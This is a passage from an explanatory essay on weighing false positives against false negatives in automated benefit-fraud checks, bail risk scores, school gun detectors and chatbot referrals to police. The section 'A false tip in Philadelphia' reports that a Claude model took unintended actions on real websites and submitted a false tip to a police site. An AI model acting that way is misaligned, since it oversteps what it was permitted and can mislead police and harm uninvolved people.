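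A large share of the flagged families are still innocent, so precision has improved only modestly. The harm of a false flag has fallen much more, because most wrongly flagged families should now get a letter and keep their benefit.

### When the claimant is the last check

An officer at a traffic stop can discover a misread plate by walking up to the car, but in all three benefit systems the agency left finding errors mostly to the person it had flagged. The chance that later checks miss an error therefore depends largely on how likely the claimant is to reply, find the documents and win the argument.

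The documents were hard to get. Australians had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, sometimes from employers who had no reason to help. British parents had to send travel tickets, bank statements, and letters from a school and a doctor. In Michigan, the state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not given people adequate notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state then argued that its law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Congressman Sander Levin replied that the US Department of Labor had told him this limit did not apply to cases the state had mishandled under federal rules.

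An agency that treats a missing reply as proof also makes its own statistics less reliable, because a parent who has emigrated and a parent who is in hospital may both fail to answer a letter. By January 2026 HMRC had decided that 5,600 people who had not replied had left the country, though it later corrected that month's figures. Most of them probably had left, since a parent still in Britain has a good reason to phone when the money stops. But the number of claimants HMRC considers ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, as people asked it to reconsider. HMRC may also have wrongly cleared some people, because it let many confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office thinks this probably made the check easier to pass.

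A successful appeal may help only the person who made it. By the end of May 2017, an Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions. The government did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and it continued averaging for another two and a half years.

The harm also grows while the claimant tries to correct the error. An average family on child benefit gets about £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, so if payments stop, it has lost about £120 after three weeks and £480 after twelve. The consequences may grow faster than the amount lost, because a family can cover the first weeks from savings and then fall behind on rent. A false debt does far less harm than a month in a cell, but if it did a thousandth as much, 100,000 false debts would do as much harm as 100 such months. An agency can send that many debt letters without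 any of its staff seeing someone suffer.

### Repaying the money

A benefit office can reply that its mistakes are reversible, because it can restore a payment or cancel a debt, whereas nobody can give Angela Lipps back the five months she spent in jail. This argument has some merit. HMRC backdated the payments of families it found eligible, and had finished with 76% of them by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It says complaints stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid only 51 people compensation, totalling £3,200. Australia had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million by the time it reached its first settlement.

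Repayment can take many years, though. Australia began its refunds in July 2020, five years after the scheme started. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the fixed payments from the second settlement between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment must wait until mid-2028 or later. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average because it had no data.

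Meanwhile people have to live without the money. Benefit claimants are poorer than most people, and Murphy noted that many could hardly afford to repay sums they did not owe. He received 680 objections to the first settlement from people who described financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being called welfare cheats. Some had considered suicide, and one woman told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he didn't owe. The Royal Commission heard from mothers in the same position, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

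Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement has a category for people who became mentally ill because someone close to them died, a harm that refunds come too late to prevent.

Many other victims never ask for their money. Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything from the second Australian settlement, so people who had already had to prove they owed no debt then had to apply for compensation. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that few people were harmed. HMRC compensated 51 people, about 0.4% of the families whose payments it wrongly suspended, but it paid only those who could show financial loss or distress.

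Suppose an agency wrongly takes $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and a refund still leaves a tenth of the harm because of the delay and worry. If everyone gets a refund, the remaining harm is equivalent to $200,000. If 400 people get no refund because they never contest the debt, the remaining harm is 600 × $200 plus 400 × $2,000, or $920,000. That is more than four times as much harm from the same false positive rate and the same amount wrongly taken. The agency would also record the 400 uncontested debts as savings.

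How easily an error can be reversed therefore depends on who has to start the process. The 5,327 British families that HMRC cleared from payroll records got their money back without sending anything. Australia also identified the averaged debts itself in 2020 and wrote to the people it owed refunds. Both governments already had the information they needed to find these errors before they took any money.

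### The cost of missed fraud

Agencies also do harm when they pay people who aren't entitled to the money. Michigan has made both errors. After March 2020 it overpaid more than $6 billion on claims that it should have flagged for review as potentially fraudulent, according to an audit reported in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). The estimate in the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* is higher. Losses on that scale justify a low threshold for having someone review a claim, but not for imposing a penalty, which the MiDAS findings did without anyone reviewing the claim.

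Child benefit has smaller losses. HMRC put error and fraud at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of what it paid out, and most of it came from parents who had not reported a change in their circumstances. The first round of travel checks saved about £60 million, or roughly £6,450 for each ineligible family.

HMRC's original policy looks defensible at first under the threshold formula. About 39% of the families it flagged were ineligible. If missing one of them costs £6,450, acting on every flag is worthwhile as long as a wrongful suspension does less than about £4,100 of harm (6,450 × 0.39 / 0.61). A few weeks without child benefit probably does less harm than that to most families.

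But the formula gives that answer only if HMRC's choice is between suspending a family and ignoring it. HMRC could also ask first and suspend a month later if nobody replied, as it does now. This costs the public one more month of benefit, or about £170, for each ineligible family. For all 9,300 that comes to about £1.6 million, or about £110 for each of the 14,400 eligible families. Suspending first was therefore better only if sparing an eligible family the sudden loss was worth less than £110. That threshold would be higher if many eligible families failed to reply within the month, and lower if HMRC recovered some of the extra payments. In the United States, whether a government may stop a benefit before hearing from the claimant is also a constitutional question, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

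HMRC did consider the burden on innocent families before the expansion. It expected a "small additional administrational burden" for those who had to confirm their entitlement, and preferred this to asking all claimants to reconfirm regularly. Asking all 6.9 million families to fill in a form would be the worse choice unless a wrongful suspension is about 480 times as bad as the form. But HMRC's estimate of the burden left out the weeks that wrongly suspended families would spend without the money. HMRC also forecast that the checks, together with some smaller ones, would return about £14 for every £1 spent. That ratio compares the fraud and error prevented with what the government spends to prevent it, so a wrongful suspension adds to the cost only when HMRC has to pay someone to correct it.

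## Risk scores for bail and probation

Unlike HMRC, some American criminal justice agencies have put a number on how bad each kind of error is, and statisticians have built those numbers into forecasts of who will commit a crime.

### Asking an agency for a cost ratio

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has built several of these forecasts. He first asks the officials who will use a forecast how much worse it is to miss a person who goes on to offend than to flag a person who doesn't. Their answer is the cost ratio. He then trains a random forest, which classifies each new case by a vote of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random sample of past cases. To reduce misses, he gives offenders more than their true share of each sample. He counts the errors on cases that were not used to train the trees, and adjusts the mix until the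 ratio of false positives to false negatives is close to the cost ratio.

Philadelphia's probation and parole department used this method to forecast murder. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, the department had been supervising nearly everyone the same way, with a 20-to-30-minute meeting about once a month, and wanted to focus on the people most likely to become violent. Its officials agreed that missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Berk's team trained the forest on 30,000 people, 322 of whom were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, and tested it on about 33,000 others. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (Seed 2009), a letter criticizing the study, reports the errors in the test.

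| Within two years | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with murder or attempted murder | 150 | 198 |
| Not charged | 2,193 | about 30,650 |

The random forest flagged 43% of the people who were later charged, and its false positive rate was 6.7%. About 6% of the people it flagged were later charged, six times the rate in the whole group. The department set up a special unit for the flagged people in which each officer had far fewer cases.

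Seed objected that the developers had misused the ratio. They had made the forecast produce roughly ten false alarms for every miss, which is different from treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold formula gives a cutoff of 1/11, or 9.1%, and the average person flagged had a probability below that. With each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 10, the forecast's errors in the test added up to 4,173, whereas flagging nobody would have scored 3,480. A forecast that made five misses and five false alarms would fail Berk's target, although it would be far better than the real one however the errors were weighted.

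The forecast beats flagging nobody only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Seed took a false alarm to mean holding someone in prison needlessly, but the officials were thinking mainly of the cost of closer supervision and extra services. Most people would say a murder is at least 15 times as bad as some unnecessary meetings with a probation officer, so the department's flags were probably worthwhile even though its stated ratio did not support them. The same flags would be much harder to defend as grounds for jail. Philadelphia's judges had already asked to see the murder forecasts when deciding bail.

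Matching error counts to a target ratio sometimes gives the right answer. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) describes a forecast of violent crime with a target of eight false alarms per miss. Among white offenders, the forecast produced 11,246 false alarms and 1,527 misses, and correctly flagged 1,975 people. About 15% of its flags were correct, which is above the 11% threshold implied by treating a miss as eight times as bad as a false alarm.

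Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, later applied the method to hearings where a magistrate reads out the charges and decides whether to release or detain the person until the next hearing. Using more than 28,000 cases from one large city, the forest predicted whether a person would have a domestic violence arrest involving an injury, one without an injury, or none over two years. Because many officials consider it far worse to release a future attacker than to detain a harmless person, the forest was built to class someone as a good risk only on strong evidence. Those classifications were right about 90% of the time.

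About 20% of the people whom magistrates released had a new domestic violence arrest within two years. Berk and colleagues estimated that releasing only those the forest classed as good risks could cut the rate to 10%, which might avert more than 1,000 arrests a year. That estimate doesn't settle whether the policy is worthwhile, because the policy could detain very different numbers of people who would not have been arrested again. For example, suppose magistrates would otherwise release 1,000 people, 200 of whom would have a new arrest. If the forest cleared 800 of them, the policy would detain 80 people who would not have been arrested again. If it cleared 600, the policy would detain 260 such people, and the arrest rate among those released would still be 10%. PhillyVoice reported that no court had used the program for real decisions.

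### Blackstone and Kaplan

Lawyers were weighing these errors long before statisticians were. In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan worked out how certain a jury should be, given the harm of each error. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a 1976 article, sets out the derivation. It balances the expected harm of convicting against that of acquitting, just as the threshold formula does for an officer who can stop a car or let it go. If Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt, P, is high enough that

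P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by Di gives Di / (Di + Dg). This is the officer's formula, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), with a conviction in place of the stop. Dominitz and Manski trace the result to a medical paper, but Kaplan published it seven years earlier. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should be more than 10/11, or 91%, sure before convicting. If the errors are equally bad, it only needs to be more than 50% sure, which is roughly the standard in civil cases.

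*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that Blackstone's maxim does not set the standard of proof at 91%, as many writers had concluded, because Blackstone was counting errors and Kaplan was weighing how bad they are. Suppose the evidence in one court leaves each of 1,000 defendants 95% likely to be guilty. Juries with a 91% threshold convict them all, including 50 innocent people, and free no guilty person. If the evidence in another court leaves each of 1,000 defendants 90% likely to be guilty, the same threshold frees them all, including 900 guilty people, and convicts no innocent person. The ratio of errors depends on the strength of the evidence and how many defendants are guilty, as well as on the threshold. Berk's team confused the same two ratios in Philadelphia when it treated a ratio of how bad the errors are as a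 ratio of how many occur.

Read as costs, the ratios that people have chosen for different decisions are very far apart.

| Decision | Worse error | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a probationer as a future killer | Miss, 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Flag someone as likely to commit violence | Miss, 8 to 1 | 11% |
| Flag someone as likely to miss court | False alarm, 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Convict a defendant | False alarm, 10 to 1 | 91% |

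The court-date figure comes from *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), which provisionally adopted it because it roughly matched what the people affected preferred. Much of the spread makes sense because a missed hearing does much less harm than a murder and so justifies fewer false alarms. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent largely because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, and that nothing in that history justifies it today.

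Courts have accepted part of Kaplan's reasoning. In 1970 Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court cited him in *In re Winship*, and wrote that the choice of a standard of proof should reflect the social harm of each error. But the law fixes one standard for all criminal trials, whereas Kaplan thought the required probability should vary with the crime and even the defendant. Ligertwood shows that this could lead a jury to convict on slight evidence. If burglaries have plagued a district and the suspect is unemployed, with no family to support and a long record, the jury might decide that convicting him would do little harm even if he were innocent. The law doesn't allow this, and it usually keeps a defendant's record from the jury, but a risk score used at a bail hearing is based mostly on that record.

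### The Public Safety Assessment and its matrix

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. Scientists built it with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It combines a person's age with eight facts about the current case and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed hearings. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and has a separate flag for the risk of violence. The scoring is the same everywhere and does not use race or sex.

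Local officials write a separate grid, the release conditions matrix, which matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, everyone with the highest score for missing court is at risk level 5, whatever their score for a new arrest, and a violence flag raises anyone's level by one. Officials who fill in the matrix are judging severity, since they decide how much restriction a given risk justifies. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that these choices usually reflect local policy goals, laws and resources.

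Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports users of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), tells officials in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* to design the matrix for a typical person. When they first design it, they don't know how often people with each score succeed locally. Many also want stricter treatment for anyone facing a serious violent charge, because a first-time offender charged with such a crime can score very low. Such an adjustment reflects how bad a second crime might be, not how likely it is. The organization's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says a matrix should have no automatic "bump-ups" for the severity of a charge, and that judges can handle exceptions case by case.

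Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) advises jurisdictions to validate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before using it, or within a year at the latest, and again every few years. Validation checks whether people with higher scores miss court or get arrested more often. It can't show whether the matrix that links scores to release conditions is sensible. A county could change one cell from a text-message reminder to $5,000 bail, and every accuracy figure for the score would stay the same.

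The organization tells counties to review their results and adjust the matrix, and the effects of the conditions in its cells can be tested. According to its guide, research shows that reminders improve court attendance by roughly 30% to 50%. Sound studies have not shown that requiring money before release improves attendance or safety, and supervision has had mixed results. The organization therefore says a matrix should never include detention or money bail. Detention also requires a hearing under state law, and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release.

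### How judges used the score in Utah and Wisconsin

Two randomized trials tested what happens when judges see the PSA and the local matrix's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the matrix recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. In both trials, judges saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. The researchers calculated it for everyone, so they could also compare it with decisions made without it.

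| Share of all cases | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 42% | 48% | 70% | 76% |
| Judge was harsher | 53% | 46% | 9% | 7% |
| Judge was more lenient | 5% | 6% | 21% | 17% |
| Judge set cash bail | 82% | 76% | 25% | 26% |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with its recommendation by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah. They still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the Wisconsin cases and half of the Utah ones. When Utah judges saw the score, they set cash bail for 72% of the people the tool recommended releasing without cash bail, compared with 80% when they had not seen it.

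The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, while the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. The two groups of defendants differed, but the scoring was identical, so a false alarm could have very different consequences in the two states. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the Wisconsin judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool alone would have been worse, mainly because it would have set cash bail for more people who did not need it.

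### Errors nobody can see

A court finds out when someone a judge released commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because that person never had the chance to show it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An agency can therefore count its false negatives but not its false positives, so its records will tend to make detention look better than it is.

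Randomization provides a partial way round this. Suppose H is the share of arrested people who would avoid a new arrest if the judge released them without bail. Nobody knows H, but it should be about the same in both halves of a trial, because chance decided who went into each. Each of these people either goes free without bail or has bail set unnecessarily, so

share given unnecessary bail = H − share released without bail who had no new arrest

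Subtracting one half from the other cancels H, so the change in unnecessary bail is known even though its total isn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this result and used it in Wisconsin.

In the Utah figures, 16.1% of all defendants went free without bail and had no new arrest within two years when judges could not see the score, compared with 20.6% when they could. Showing the score therefore spared about 45 in every 1,000 defendants from unnecessary cash bail. The share released without bail and arrested again also rose, from 2.2% to 3.0%, or about eight more people per 1,000.

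By this estimate, showing the score was worthwhile if a new arrest is less than about five times as bad as unnecessary bail. That figure is rough because it depends on the difference between about 110 and 145 arrests. Showing the score would have done more harm than good at Philadelphia's ratio of 10 to 1, but that ratio was for murder, and these arrests include any offence that can lead to jail. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay and go home.

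A trial of this kind can only compare ways of deciding. It doesn't show how many people a county is needlessly holding, and it requires judges to agree to work without the score in some cases. Imai and colleagues go further by assuming that they saw everything the judges saw. This is plausible in Utah because the judges there had only the file. They used a language model to take account of the arresting officers' written statements. The results could be wrong if the judges relied on anything outside the file.

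They also point out a gap in risk scores themselves. A score estimates what a person will do if released, whereas the judge needs to know how much bail or jail would change that. They sort people into four groups:

- Safe people would have no new arrest either way.
- Preventable cases would have one only if released without bail.
- Hopeless cases would have one either way.
- Backlash cases would have one only if the judge set bail.

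The last group may exist because jail can make people's lives less stable. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016) reported in its coverage of the domestic violence study that even a few days in jail can cost someone a job.

Suppose a new crime does 10 units of harm, and bail does 2 units of harm to the person who has to find the money or stay in jail. Two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released, so they have the same risk score. Bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10%, which avoids 3 units of expected harm and is worth the 2 units it does. It would cut the second defendant's chance only to 35%, which avoids half a unit of expected harm but still does 2. Imai and colleagues would give each decision and outcome its own harm value, and add a penalty for regret when a judge imposes bail that turns out to be unnecessary. This describes the choice better than a single ratio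 does, but someone has to choose more numbers.

### Who chooses the ratio and who bears the cost

Officials, rather than the people being detained, choose how to weight a risk score's errors. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), the officials responsible for arraignments provisionally treated all errors as equally bad. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends that a matrix be written by a team that includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and people who work with victims, but its list doesn't mention anyone who has been detained.

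Officials also have a reason to overstate the harm of a miss. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes the case of Michael Ballard, whose release on parole led to four deaths, and notes that such cases push decision-makers towards holding people who are no threat. The public seldom hears about those people. The National Institute of Justice said in *Statistical Model Shows Promise in Forecasting Future Offending* that Philadelphia's later forecasts were expressly designed to overestimate risk.

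Defenders of the method answer that a judge who works by instinct also trades one error against the other, at a rate nobody can see. The Utah figures support this. Before seeing any score, the judges set cash bail for four in five of the people the tool would have released, and nobody had to defend that choice in a policy document. If an agency publishes a written ratio, outsiders can at least challenge it, and they could compare it with surveys of how bad the public thinks jail is.

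A harder objection is that the person kept in jail bears the harm, while the benefit goes to a stranger who might otherwise have become a victim. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* points out that Kaplan's formula requires such harms to be comparable between people. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) argued that mathematical methods in trials conflict with other important values, even where they would make verdicts more accurate.

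Any standard of proof involves the same tradeoff, because a stricter one protects innocent defendants but leaves some future victims less safe. However, a verdict is about what the defendant did, while a bail forecast is based on what people with similar records tend to do, and a harmless person cannot disprove it. The objection is weakest when a flag leads to help. A Philadelphia probationer whom the random forest wrongly flagged might have received therapy or job training along with the extra meetings. If flags led to jail instead, about 15 people would be locked up needlessly for every correct forecast.

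*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) proposes using the same cost ratio for every protected group, so that jailing a harmless Black defendant counts for as much as jailing a harmless white one. This rule is fair in that it values each person's freedom equally, but it doesn't equalize the number of errors. The forecasts are trained on arrests, so if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, more of its members will score above any common threshold.

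## Gun detectors in schools and chatbot reports to police

Philadelphia's probation officials treated failing to flag a future killer as ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A school that misses a student with a gun could lose several children, so it might reasonably choose a much higher ratio. If it counted only false alarms, it could minimize its errors by switching its detectors off. But a false alarm about a gun can lead police to point their guns at a teenager, so both errors can be severe. AI companies face a similar choice when a user seems to be planning violence and staff must decide whether to tell the police.

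### The alert at Kenwood High School

The Virginia company Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in ordinary security camera footage. Baltimore County, Maryland, had connected it to cameras in all its schools by spring 2024. Omnilert's staff review the stronger alerts before forwarding them, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The school district's safety office then either calls the police or cancels the alert. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), principals and other staff get copies of alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

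On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

1. At 7:04 pm Omnilert sent an alert.
2. By 7:06 two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it.
3. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
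4. At 7:23 the first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told a local television station that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. He and three friends sued Omnilert, the school board and the police in November 2026, claiming that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), alleges that one officer said as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

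The state's inspector general for education investigated how a cancelled alert could lead to this. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message. The principal had opened the link in the alert, watched the video and zoomed in, which can hide a new text on a phone. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

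Each step also removed information. According to the complaint, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. The principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, and the officers on their way heard only about a person with a weapon, not that three reviewers had looked at the images and seen no gun. Unlike a stolen-car alert, this report gave them a specific reason to draw their guns, and the police department defended their response.

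The reviewers made no mistake, so testing them would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from sending the alert to other people, any of whom could miss the cancellation and call the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the district cancels 3,000 alerts in two years and sends each to 15 people, for a total of 45,000 copies. If one copy in 45,000 leads to such a call, the district can expect one armed response to a cancelled alert every two years. Sending each alert to three people would cut that rate by four-fifths if all recipients are equally likely to make this mistake.

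The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app, which would show everyone an alert in the same format. The district accepted both recommendations, retrained its administrators and told them to contact a safety director if an alert worries them. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A cancellation may then never reach the officers.

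### How many alerts are false

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, then, about 400 alerts reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

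The students' lawyers describe this as a false positive rate above 99%, but Matthews points out that some of the alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The figure also measures precision rather than the false positive rate. A call to the police doesn't prove there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood alert, police responded to another at Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The district says the system has helped prevent bad outcomes, but has not published how many real guns the system found.

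Low precision does little harm when the response to an alert is to look at a picture. If a reviewer spends a minute on each of 3,000 alerts, the reviews take 50 hours of the district's staff time in two years. Low precision matters much more when someone skips the review. Anyone who then took the 90% figure literally would be misled. Fewer than one in 100 alerts need the police, so if scores that high are common, they are not calibrated.

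The company blamed the false alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and does not use information about race. That reasoning is weak, because such software can still make more mistakes with one group, and only a count of false alerts by group would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

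### The gun the cameras missed in Nashville

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. The district had bought Omnilert for $1 million, according to Nashville Scene, and the software did not detect his pistol.

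District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, ABC 17 News reported. The company also blames the district's choice of cameras. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that, according to the company, the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, arguing that it had not properly disclosed limits such as distance and lighting.

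If the camera had no usable view of the pistol, the system would have missed it at any threshold, and a lower one would only have produced more alerts about phones and umbrellas. The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and put another detection system in its middle and high schools, which addresses the cause more directly than changing the threshold would.

The Antioch gunman fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds, according to Campus Alert Archive's *17 Seconds, 10 Shots, One Tweet*. At Kenwood, reviewers needed up to two minutes to judge the alert, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. An alert at Antioch could have helped only if the gun had been visible well before the first shot.

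In the threshold formula, a miss should count only for the harm that acting on an alert would have prevented. If a shooting does 1,000 units of harm and an alert would prevent one shooting in 20, a miss counts as 50 units. A school board that enters the full 1,000 will accept about 20 times as many false alarms for each gun found as it should.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A chatbot company may see warning signs months before an attack. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person carried out a shooting that left eight people dead.

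OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not referred the account to police because staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling them, which the company denies.

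OpenAI now uses looser criteria for referring accounts to police. O'Leary wrote that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She dated the work on them to "several months" before her letter, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada that it would provide a direct contact point for Canadian police and regularly review the thresholds in its automated detection.

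OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one referral per million users or fewer. It has given no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals involved real danger. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, and the most useful figure it could include is how many referrals the police found credible.

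### A false tip in Philadelphia

An AI system can also send the police a tip that no person has approved. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case.

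The tip was marked as spam, so this false positive did almost no harm. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, though it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police reasonably called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A detective who believed the tip would have had two months to act on it, and at Kenwood even a cancellation within two minutes was not enough.

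A stream of such tips would also make genuine ones harder to find. If a police site receives 1,000 tips a year and 50 are useful, a detective reads an average of 20 to find a useful one. Add 4,000 false tips written by machines, and the average rises to 100. A spam filter would solve this, but it would also discard some true tips, which could leave a murder unsolved. A referral from OpenAI is much less likely to end up in a spam folder because a company's staff stand behind it, so the police are more likely to act on it, whether it is right or wrong.

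### The threshold when attacks are rare

An invented example shows how severity and rarity affect the choice. A chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Staff sort the worrying accounts into three groups, which include 80 of the planners. The other 20 give no sign of their plans.

| Group | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plans: a target, a weapon and a date | 20 | 180 | 10% |
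| Vague plans: details but no date | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |
| Violent talk | 30 | 29,970 | 0.1% |

Suppose an armed police visit does 1 unit of harm to a harmless person, an attack does 1,000, and visiting a planner prevents the attack one time in five. Failing to refer a planner then does 200 units of harm on average, so the company should refer users whose chance of planning an attack is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. That means referring users with specific or vague plans. Compared with referring nobody, this prevents 50 × 200 = 10,000 units of harm and causes 3,150, a net gain of 6,850. Referring the violent talkers too would prevent another 6,000 units and cause almost 30,000.

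If police visits and attacks were both twice as bad, the threshold would stay at 0.5%. If visits alone were ten times as bad, perhaps because officers sometimes shoot, the threshold would rise to about 4.8%, and the company should refer only users with specific plans.

If there were only ten planners and they wrote the same kinds of things, the threshold would still be 0.5%, but the share of planners would fall to about 1.1% among users with specific plans and 0.1% among those with vague ones. Again, only the specific plans would justify a referral, even though nobody's view of the harms had changed.

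The formula can be rewritten to show both effects. Acting is worthwhile when p / (1 − p) is at least C_FP / C_FN. If L is how many times as common the evidence is among planners as among harmless users, and b is the base rate, then by Bayes' rule

p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

so the company should act when

L ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

With one planner per million users and a cost ratio of 1 to 200, L has to be at least about 5,000 to justify a referral. Vague plans meet this threshold, since 30% of planners and about 0.003% of harmless users express them, which makes L about 10,000. Violent talk does not, with an L of about 1,000. If attacks were ten times as rare, the required L would be ten times as high, but it would stay the same if attacks were also ten times as harmful. So neither the severity of the harm nor the rarity of attacks is enough by itself to decide whether to refer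 a user.

### Calling before visiting

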